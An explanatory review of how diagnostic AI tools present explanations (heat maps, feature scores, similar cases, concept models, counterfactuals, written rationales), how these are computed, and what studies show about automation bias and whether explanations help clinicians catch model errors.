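# Explanations in diagnostic AI: how they reach clinicians and whether they help catch errors

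## Diagnostic AI, explanations and how error detection is measured

Diagnostic AI tools are programs that use a trained model to suggest, score or check a diagnosis for a clinician. Developers train the model on past cases with known answers until it can make a prediction from a new patient's data. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly broader definition that includes software that would replace the clinician but excludes programs that only apply fixed rules.

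*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how doctors perform with AI support, cites an estimate that diagnostic error affects about 12 million adult outpatients in the United States each year. AI tools could prevent some of these errors, but they also make their own, so many display a reason beside the answer. A clinician who sees a bad reason should become suspicious of the answer. An explanation is anything on the screen that accounts for the model's output. It may be a heat map, which colours the regions of an image that most influenced the prediction, or a past case that the model treats as similar. It may also be a feature score, which shows how much one input, such as a lab value, raised or lowered the prediction, or a rationale written in ordinary language. According to Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, all these methods are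 meant to help users know when to trust a prediction.

Diagnostic AI tools come in three main kinds. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label or a score. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the standard method of two readers per mammogram. A risk score estimates the chance of a condition from the patient's record. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals installed, alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A language-model assistant generates text and can discuss a whole case. Goh and colleagues gave physicians written cases to work through, some with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

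A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but Sánchez points out that checking a paragraph that proposes a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching the diagnosis oneself. He suggests this difference in effort may explain why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended cases, though he notes that no trial has tested this.

### Explanation, interpretability and transparency

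People use these three words loosely for one another, and the differences matter for what a clinician can catch.

An explanation of a single output concerns one patient, such as why the model labelled a particular mole "melanoma". Most such explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after the model has made its prediction. Sánchez calls them approximations. A small change to the input can alter them, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

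An inherently interpretable model needs no separate procedure to explain its predictions, because people can see how it calculates them. If a score adds two points for a fast heart rate and three for a high lactate level, a nurse could redo the sum on paper. Generalised additive models, which Sánchez gives as an example, are a more flexible version in which each input contributes separately and the prediction is the sum of the contributions. The prediction may still be wrong for a given patient.

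Transparency about training and testing covers facts about the tool as a whole, such as which hospitals supplied the data, how often the tool was right, and in which patients. Kuo and colleagues reviewed 44 interview and focus-group studies about diagnostic AI and had to extend the standard framework for health technology to include the data behind a tool. A clinician who sees a heat map may still not know whether anyone tested the tool on patients like hers. Even if she knows the test results, she may not know whether the tool's answer for her current patient is wrong.

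### How the models go wrong

Some errors are isolated misses, in which the model gets one case wrong but usually handles that type of case well. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its skin-diagnosis experiments, in which the model labelled an irregular but benign mole as melanoma.

Systematic bias is a pattern of error in one group of patients. The best-known case, from a field close to diagnostic AI, is a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose audit Sánchez summarises, examined it using the records of 49,618 people. The developers had trained it to predict health spending, as a stand-in for illness. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm failed to select many of the Black patients who needed help. When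 the auditors simulated a version that predicted illness directly, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the disease. Suppose doctors draw on the skin around moles that worry them. If the marked moles in the training images are melanomas more often than the unmarked ones, a model can learn to give higher melanoma scores to images with ink. According to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of skin-image models, clinicians want explanations mainly because they need to know whether a model is responding to the lesion or to an artifact in the picture.

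Finally, a model can receive an input unlike the cases it trained on, perhaps because of a rare presentation, a new scanner or a different population. Xu and colleagues found that their models did better than people on subtle disease and worse when the symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected.

An explanation for one patient can expose only some of these errors. If a heat map highlights ink on the skin, a clinician can see that the model is relying on the ink. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of the spending algorithm's output, however, would have listed past costs and visits and given a doctor no reason to object, because the flaw was in what the developers had trained the model to predict. In an independent test across 38,455 hospital stays, the sepsis score missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Hospitals had been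 using it without knowing this. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a tool performs across a population.

### The chain from explanation to patient

The claim that explanations make diagnostic AI safer depends on five things. The AI's error must show in the explanation. The clinician must look at the explanation, recognise that something is wrong with it, and override the AI's answer. The patient must then be better off as a result.

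In the inked mole example, a coarse heat map may cover both the ink and the mole, which hides the error. A doctor in a busy clinic may read the label and skip the heat map. If she does look, she may see the colour over the ink and assume that the model was detecting the edge of the lesion. Even if she doubts the model, she may refer the patient because referral is the safer choice for her. If she overrides the model, her own diagnosis must still be correct and come early enough to change the treatment.

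Losses along such a chain multiply. In a hypothetical example where each of the five links holds 80% of the time, about one error in three would end in a benefit to the patient (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Clinicians catch some errors without an explanation because they disagree with the answer, so an explanation should be credited only with the extra errors they catch because of it. An explanation can also lead a person to abandon a correct doubt. In Xu and colleagues' example of the benign mole, the written rationale noted that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma, and a lay reader could not have known that it was misleading here.

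Most research has not tested how explanations affect the people who use them. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, reports that only three of 37 studies that applied explanation methods to skin-cancer images examined how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, can weaken the links that depend on the clinician. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medical software.

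In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave every one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images and guiding the next step in care. A suggested category appeared with each image. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the tool's credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

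Inexperienced radiologists gave the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the supposed AI when it suggested a category higher than the correct one, which in practice would cause unnecessary alarm and further tests.

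These numbers compare good advice with bad, without unaided readings as a baseline, so a fall of 60 points combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Some wrong ratings may not have copied the suggestion, since a reader could reject one wrong category and choose another. Sánchez adds that twelve errors in 40 is far more than clinical systems make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The very experienced group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. Pictures of the interface in the release show a heat map that readers could switch on and off. The fall occurred even with the heat map available, but there was no comparison group without it, so its effect is unknown.

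*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the missing unaided baseline, though on a small scale. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable when they worked alone and 7 of 30 when they saw the marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Because the same people judged the same scans both ways, the harm to inexperienced readers is clear. The very experienced readers were less affected than the experts in the mammography study, but with only 30 readings in each group, that difference may mean little.

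A tool can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag an abnormality. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. Such misses are a problem for the theory that explanations help clinicians catch errors by revealing faulty reasoning, because a tool that marks nothing will often give no explanation to check.

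### Adherence and override

To find out whether explanations help clinicians catch errors, researchers have to distinguish adhering to correct AI advice from overriding incorrect advice. A clinician adheres when her final decision matches the AI's advice and overrides when it differs.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician adheres | Correct adherence | Overreliance |
| Clinician overrides | Underreliance | Corrective override |

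The two most important figures are how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often they override it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, uses the term "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By this definition, people who accept everything from an accurate system are merely complying, even though they will score well.

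A single rate of agreement with the AI shows very little about how well people catch its errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right in 60 of 90 yes-or-no cases and people follow it in 60, an agreement rate of two-thirds. They get all 90 cases right if the 30 answers they override are the AI's errors, but only 30 right if those 30 answers were correct.

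Average accuracy is a better measure, but it still hides how often users catch the AI's errors, which is what matters for safety. If the mammography percentages held for a hypothetical AI that is right 95% of the time, the inexperienced radiologists would average about 76.7% correct and the very experienced ones about 80.5%. The groups would differ by only about four points overall, but by almost 26 points on the cases the AI gets wrong. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, so those errors count for less in the average, and a study of a good tool can report a substantial overall gain even when its users catch hardly any of the mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, make the general point that the same gain in accuracy can come from accepting correct advice more often or from distinguishing good advice from bad.

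Their own experiment, on used cars, shows that extra information can make an AI's advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to find. The 240 participants judged car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, participants who saw them followed the advice more, even though the researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not its sources agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference.

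A doctor can also adhere to an AI's advice by coincidence, without relying on it, as when the AI says "melanoma" and the doctor would have said so anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore treats reliance as unmeasurable wherever the first human judgment already matches the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise counts only the cases in which a person's recorded first answer differed from the AI's, and calculates how often people switched, separately for correct and incorrect advice. Where no first answer was recorded, it estimates switching by comparing people who received advice with others who did not. Studies that record a judgment before showing the AI's answer measure reliance more cleanly.

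### Combining the two effects

The effect of a tool on average accuracy depends on how it changes people's answers in each situation and on how often each situation arises:

change in accuracy = *a* × (change when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (change when the AI is wrong)

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. If *a* is high, the first term dominates.

Xu and colleagues' preprint gives the numbers needed to try this. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a new title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one of the two experiments, 623 people with no medical background judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without AI advice. Each person saw twelve images, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two, an accuracy of 83.3%. One group got a basic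 output, consisting of the AI's answer and its confidence. Three other groups also got an explanation. The table shows the change in the percentage of correct answers for each group.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Formula at 83.3% | Overall change reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic output | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +6.3 |
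| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +7.7 |

The formula reproduces the reported totals to within rounding. The displays that raised accuracy more when the AI was correct also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. One would expect this if the explanations made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them tell its correct answers from its errors.

The losses are larger than the gains in every row, as Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, pointed out in an interview with Zewe. Part of the reason may be that participants started at about 70% correct on a two-way choice, so good advice could raise their accuracy by at most 30 points, while bad advice could lower it by up to 70.

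When the AI is right 83.3% of the time, showing the rationale raises average accuracy by about 2.9 points over the basic output. In every 1,000 images, it produces about 40 more correct answers where the AI is right and about 11 more mistakes where the AI is wrong. The advantage shrinks as the AI becomes less accurate. The rationale raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.5 points when the AI is wrong. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the two displays break even where 4.8 × *a* equals 6.5 × (1 − *a*), which is at about 57.5%. Below that, the basic output gives higher average accuracy. Xu and colleagues do not report this break-even point, but it follows from their figures.

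By the same arithmetic, people do worse with the basic output than with no AI once the AI's accuracy drops below about 63%, and worse with the rationale once it drops below about 61%. The two displays perform equally well only at a still lower accuracy, where both do harm. For any AI accurate enough to be useful to these participants, then, a comparison of averages will favour the rationale, even though it leads them into more of the AI's errors.

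The break-even point is only approximate. Each person saw only two wrong answers, and after adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra loss from the rationale at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. The formula also assumes that people's behaviour stays the same as *a* changes, but someone who kept catching the AI's mistakes would probably trust it less. The estimate is also for lay users. The 153 primary care physicians in the companion experiment, who had a harder task, lost little or nothing when the AI was wrong.

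Accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight, although missing a melanoma, which can kill, is worse than needlessly scaring someone about a harmless mole. Most of the participants' improvement with AI came from harmless moles that they would otherwise have called melanoma. At 83.3% accuracy, the rationale's advantage over the basic output disappears if each extra mistake it causes does more than about 3.7 times the harm that each extra correct answer prevents.

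## How the explanations are produced

The heat maps, similar cases and written rationales in Xu and colleagues' skin experiments came from three unrelated procedures. Each used different information about the model and its prediction, and the information it left out determines which errors a clinician cannot find.

Heat maps are the most studied type of explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Grad-CAM, the most common way of making a heat map, appeared in 20 of them. SHAP, which produces feature scores, appeared in nine, counterfactuals in five and concept bottleneck models in two. Hospitals may have installed a different mix of methods.

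### Heat maps

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. These networks pass an image through a series of layers, each of which applies a set of small filters. Each filter detects a pattern and produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values where the pattern is strong. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers detect larger structures. The network uses the feature maps from the last of these layers to compute a score for each class, such as "melanoma" or "benign mole".

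Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built their method on the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between complex patterns and accurate positions. The method has six steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, usually the predicted one. Call its score *y*.
2. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient of the score, which is the rate at which *y* would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
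3. Average the gradients across each feature map. The average is the map's weight, an estimate of how much its pattern matters to the class.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
5. Replace any negative totals with zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, colour it and lay it over the image.

If *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the number in one cell of feature map *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells in the map, steps 3 to 5 are:

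*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Suppose a network had only two feature maps, one for irregular borders with a weight of 0.6 and one for ink with a weight of 0.5. A cell with a border response of 5 and no ink response gets a heat of 3 (0.6 × 5). A cell with an ink response of 6 and no border response also gets 3 (0.5 × 6), so the two cells have the same colour. Because step 4 adds the weighted responses together, a heat map shows where the model responded but not which patterns it responded to. Real networks have hundreds of feature maps, and they are not labelled with names such as "border" and "ink".

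The map is coarse because the last layer is coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, the map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. Xu and colleagues' melanoma model, a different type of network, divides the image into squares 32 pixels wide, which gives a seven by seven grid for an image of the same size. Enlarging the grid blends neighbouring values into smooth patches of colour but adds no detail, so a patch may seem to follow the edge of a mole when the grid is too coarse to trace it.

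Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that their map could locate a cat in a photograph but did not make clear why the network had chosen "tiger cat". They therefore multiplied the map by the output of a second method that picks out fine detail, and the combined picture highlighted the animal's stripes.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) warn in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that a doctor who finds a suspicious feature in the coloured area of an image will assume that the model used it too, even if the model was responding to a ruler or a surgical mark there.

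Step 5 also leaves regions that lowered the melanoma score without colour, so they look the same as regions that had no effect. Grad-CAM can produce a map for any class, so a tool could show one for "melanoma" and another for "benign mole". A clinician who sees only the melanoma map cannot tell which regions counted against the diagnosis.

### Feature scores

Feature scores usually accompany predictions based on lab values and vital signs. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, a method for calculating these scores. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. SHAP adds the model's inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

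The score for input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*F* is the full set of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs there are two orders, so each gets a weight of one half.

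A hypothetical sepsis score has two inputs, a fast heart rate and a high lactate level. It predicts a risk of 5% for a patient with neither, 10% with a fast heart rate alone, 20% with a high lactate level alone and 45% with both. The patient whose score is being explained has both, and the baseline is a person with neither.

- **Heart rate:** revealed first, it raises the risk from 5% to 10%, a gain of 5 points. Revealed after lactate, it raises the risk from 20% to 45%, a gain of 25. The average is 15.
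- **Lactate:** revealed first, it raises the risk from 5% to 20%, a gain of 15 points. Revealed after heart rate, it raises the risk from 10% to 45%, a gain of 35. The average is 25.

The clinician sees "heart rate +15, lactate +25". The scores add up to 40, which is the prediction of 45% minus the baseline of 5%.

Lundberg and Lee show that only one way of dividing the prediction into a sum meets three conditions. The scores must add up exactly, an absent input must get zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes in a way that makes the input matter more. But the proof applies only once someone has decided what the model should assume about an input that is not yet known. That decision sets the baseline, and a different baseline gives different scores for the same patient and the same model:

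| Baseline | Baseline risk | Heart rate | Lactate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with neither sign | 5% | +15 | +25 | 40 |
| The average on a ward where half the patients have each sign, independently | 20% | +10 | +15 | 25 |
| A person with high lactate and a normal heart rate | 20% | +25 | 0 | 25 |

In the second row, the baseline is the average of the four possible risks. Knowing only the heart rate gives a risk of 27.5%, the average of 10% and 45%, and knowing only the lactate gives 32.5%. The formula then works as before. The second and third rows both explain a rise from 20% to 45%, but lactate gets most of the credit in the second and none in the third. All three rows are correct, but each compares the patient with a different baseline. A clinician who does not know the baseline cannot tell which comparison the numbers describe.

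SHAP normally uses an average baseline like the one in the second row. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, as in the invented ward. In real patients, heart rate and lactate may rise together, so the calculation can partly use combinations that rarely occur. The number of sets doubles with each added input and passes one million at 20 inputs, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample.

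Lundberg and Lee compare SHAP with LIME, an earlier method that hides parts of the input, measures how the prediction changes and fits a weighted sum to the results. With LIME's usual settings, the scores may not add up to the prediction. Both methods also work on images, where LIME hides patches by replacing them with an average of the surrounding pixels.

### Similar cases

Before an image classifier gives its answer, it converts the image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Images that the model processes in similar ways have similar embeddings. Similar-case retrieval computes the embedding of every image in a library, compares each with the embedding of the new patient's image, and displays the closest matches.

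Xu and colleagues measured closeness by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists:

distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The distance between the lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 0 because they point in the same direction, while the distance between (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 1 because they are at right angles. For each new photograph, the program selected the two closest training images with the same skin tone, light or dark, and the closest one with the other.

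The system also retrieved only images with the same label as the prediction. When the model mistook a benign mole for melanoma, the reader saw three melanomas, even if some benign moles in the library were closer matches. Without this restriction, the display could show similar images with conflicting diagnoses, which would give the clinician a reason to hesitate.

The model judges similarity by how close two photographs' embeddings are, which may not match a dermatologist's idea of similarity. Two embeddings can be close because the moles share a structure or because both photographs contain ink. If ink appears in all the retrieved pictures, a clinician may suspect that the model is using it as a shortcut, but the display does not show which shared property made the embeddings close.

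Xu and colleagues' classifier did not use the retrieved cases to reach its answer, but some other models make their predictions by comparing images with examples. Ud Din and colleagues found two studies of one such design, ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing parts of it with typical examples learned in training.

### Models that name clinical signs first

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named signs from the image, then calculates its answer from those signs alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one using 36,369 knee X-rays. It estimated ten signs that radiologists use, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then graded the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale.

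The clinician can see the estimated signs and change them. If the model has recorded a bone spur where the radiologist sees an artifact, she can correct that value, and the second stage recalculates the grade. A heat map has no comparable values to edit. In a simulation, Koh and colleagues corrected some of the model's mistakes about signs, and its grades became substantially more accurate.

Restricting the model to ten signs did not make its grades less accurate. The typical error (root-mean-square) was 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. In a second test, on bird species, the restriction slightly raised the share of wrong answers, from 17.5% to 19.9%.

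Those figures come from a version that learned both stages together, by minimising:

error in the final answer + λ × error in the signs

The number λ sets how closely the model must match the experts' labels for the signs. When λ is close to zero, the model is almost an ordinary network, and the value labelled "bone spur" can carry whatever information helps the final answer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same two tasks, acknowledges that its results depend heavily on λ. Koh and colleagues also trained versions in which the first stage learned only to match the experts' labels. Even then, a model can score well on the signs by relying on a misleading correlation if the test images contain the same correlation. Editing a sign helps only if the model's version of the sign matches the real one.

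Chanda and colleagues took a similar approach to melanoma. Their tool looks for features that dermatologists recognise under a magnifying skin scope, and labels a lesion melanoma if it detects at least two that are typical of the disease. The screen lists the features in words and outlines where the tool detected them. The tool's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on benign moles) was 81%, compared with 80% for a standard classifier. If the tool lists exactly two features and the dermatologist is sure that one is absent, the tool's rule no longer supports melanoma.

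Such tools take a lot of work to build because experts have to label the signs in the training images. For the melanoma tool, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images. A strict bottleneck model also cannot use findings outside its list, so the arthritis model could not report a fracture.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) uses the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Ideally, the change is the smallest one that works, so a program searches for an input as close as possible to the original that leads to the other result.

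Suppose the invented sepsis score triggers an alert at 40%, and the patient's risk is 45%. With a normal heart rate the risk would have been 20%, and with normal lactate 10%, so either change would have prevented the alert. To say which change is smaller, someone has to decide how many heartbeats per minute are equivalent to a given amount of lactate. The 2017 paper does not settle on a measure and suggests that several varied counterfactuals are often more informative than the single closest one.

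A counterfactual explanation describes how the model's output would change if its inputs changed, but the model may have learned nothing about causes. For example, if a lower heart rate would cancel an infection alert, a drug that slowed the patient's heart could cancel the alert while leaving the infection untreated.

With images, the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer may be useless to a human reader because it can be barely visible. A dermatologist comparing the two pictures might see no difference. Researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations, and the 2017 paper points out that searching for one is essentially the same task as searching for a counterfactual. To be useful, an image counterfactual also has to change something visible and medically meaningful. Concept bottleneck models can avoid the problem by letting the user change a clinical sign instead of the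 pixels. In the knee model, a radiologist can set the joint space to normal and see whether the grade falls.

### Written rationales

A written rationale can come from the model that made the diagnosis or from a different model prompted to justify it, and the two kinds of rationale can look identical on the screen.

In the first arrangement, a language model produces both the diagnosis and the reasons. It generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and everything written so far. In chain-of-thought text, the reasoning comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer. If the tool asks for the diagnosis first, the reasons cannot have influenced it, and the model is arguing for an answer it has already given. Even when the reasoning comes first, it is unclear whether the output really follows from it, as Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) caution in *Explainability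 of Large Language Models*.

Some tools also search for relevant documents, such as guidelines, and supply them to the model, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. If the tool shows those documents, a clinician can check whether they support the answer, but not how much they affected it.

Xu and colleagues used the second arrangement. Their own image classifier made the diagnosis, which they then sent to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that processes images and text. They instructed GPT-4V to explain the diagnosis to either a lay or a medical reader, and did not ask it for its own diagnosis. They followed the same procedure when the classifier was wrong.

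A rationale made this way contains arguments for the label, but the classifier may have chosen that label for other reasons. For example, GPT-4V could write about an irregular border even if the classifier had responded to ink. Xu and colleagues report that the text rarely mentioned absent signs and more often relied on ambiguous criteria that the lesion only partly met. A reader who checks only that each sign is present may therefore miss the error, which is in how much weight the signs are given. The researchers used the first text GPT-4V produced in each case and acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone.

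Chanda and colleagues' tool also produces written explanations, but these list the features it used to calculate the diagnosis.

### Comparing the methods

The methods also differ in how much work they leave to the reader. According to Xu and colleagues, readers have to interpret a heat map and carefully compare similar cases by eye, while a written rationale seems like a complete story but still has to be checked.

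| Method | What it can reveal | Errors it cannot show | Effort for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | A response to something outside the lesion, such as a ruler | A misreading of the right spot; neglect of evidence against the label | Work out what under the colour mattered |
| Feature scores | An implausible influence, such as a mistyped lab value | Missing information; a poor choice of what to predict | Know the baseline and judge each input |
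| Similar cases | Poor matches; an artifact that all the cases share | Closer cases with another diagnosis, if the display leaves them out | Compare several images in detail |
| Named clinical signs | A sign that the model missed or wrongly detected | Neglect of findings outside its list | Check each sign against the image |
| Counterfactual | Dependence on a medically irrelevant detail | A wrong answer that depends on medically relevant inputs | Judge whether the change is realistic and relevant |
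| Rationale from the diagnosing model | False facts; gaps in the argument | Reliance on something the text leaves out | Check the facts and redo the reasoning |
| Rationale from a second model | Weak support for the label | A shortcut or other fault in the first model's calculation | Check the signs and decide how much each should count |

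## Whether an explanation shows what the model used

None of these methods guarantees that the explanation a clinician sees describes what the model did. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a clinician, and it can be either without the other.

Suppose a model has learned to detect pneumonia partly from the portable scanner that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. The scanner leaves slight differences in brightness and grain across the whole image, so a heat map cannot mark them in any one place. If the heat map happens to highlight a cloudy patch in the lower lung, the radiologist sees a sensible reason for an answer that came largely from the scanner. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites research in which networks exploited cues not obvious to people.

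A faithful explanation can look wrong because the model relies on a spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of the film, or because it uses a genuine sign of disease that radiologists have never learned to look for. A clinician can judge only how plausible the explanation is, so when it looks strange, she cannot tell whether the problem is in the model, the method that produced the explanation or her own understanding of the disease.

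Researchers can test faithfulness without any clinicians, by changing the model or its input and checking whether the explanation changes to match.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heat map should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it adjusts during training, with random ones. They worked backwards from the layer nearest the answer, redrawing the map at each stage. In another experiment they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels.

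Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back to single pixels and discards the negative ones, produced almost the same picture from a scrambled network as from a trained one. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods and which Selvaraju and colleagues had used to highlight a tiger cat's stripes. It picks out the stripes because they are in the photograph, even if the network has not learned to recognize cats. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training, produced very similar pictures.

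Some other methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value:

heat(pixel) = value × ∂*y*/∂value

When a heat map multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, a black pixel gets no heat, whatever the network has learned, because its value is zero. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, only the digit can get heat, so even random gradients produce a map in the shape of the digit. A person who inspected the map would think the network had found the digit.

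Those networks classified everyday photographs, digits and clothing. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) repeated the weight test with Grad-CAM on two chest X-ray classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which is a newer design that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. Randomising the last layer left almost no correlation with the original maps (0.03 and −0.13, where 1 would mean the same ranking of pixels). Both classifiers' maps therefore passed, but this shows only that the maps depend on the model, and they could still omit what mattered most to its answer.

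### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps with radiologists' markings on the same X-rays. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which reuses their data, two board-certified radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and three others marked the same images to provide a human score. A heat map scored a hit if its most representative point fell inside the outline. The study tested seven widely used methods of making heat maps, and the heat maps did worse than the clinicians, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

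The gap persists with more recent classifiers. On 520 findings from the same benchmark, Chapagai and colleagues found that the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for their convolutional network and 38.1% for their vision transformer. Radiologists scored 88.8%.

Some of the hits are weak evidence of what the model used, because organs are always in roughly the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the hot area of each map, then moved the same box elsewhere or centred it. For an enlarged heart, the scoring rule counted a box in a fixed position as correct every time. The heat-map boxes beat the moved ones on only two to four of seven findings in one collection of X-rays and two of eight in another. Radiologists beat the moved boxes on four to seven findings, so the test was hard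 but possible to pass.

Agreement with a radiologist's outline measures plausibility, which may improve while faithfulness gets worse. Qiu also built a new kind of map by multiplying the classifier's map by one from a separate network that had not been trained on diagnoses. The combined map matched the radiologists' boxes better under the strict scoring rule, but it was the least faithful of the three kinds tested when Qiu covered parts of the image and measured how the classifier's score changed. The separate network had added information that the classifier never used, which made the map more plausible but less faithful.

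### Heat maps for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and replies in text. Some tools illustrate the reply with a map of the model's attention, the numbers it uses to weigh the parts of its input against one another. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) checked these maps by dividing each X-ray into a grid, usually of 256 squares, greying out one square at a time and recording how much the model's answer changed.

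If the maps were faithful, removing the brightest squares would change the answer most. The correlation between a square's brightness and the effect of removing it was −0.10 for MedGemma, an open medical model, and −0.12 for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, so brighter squares mattered slightly less, if anything. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlation was about +0.06. The sign may mean little, but with correlations this close to zero, the maps are useless for seeing what drove an answer.

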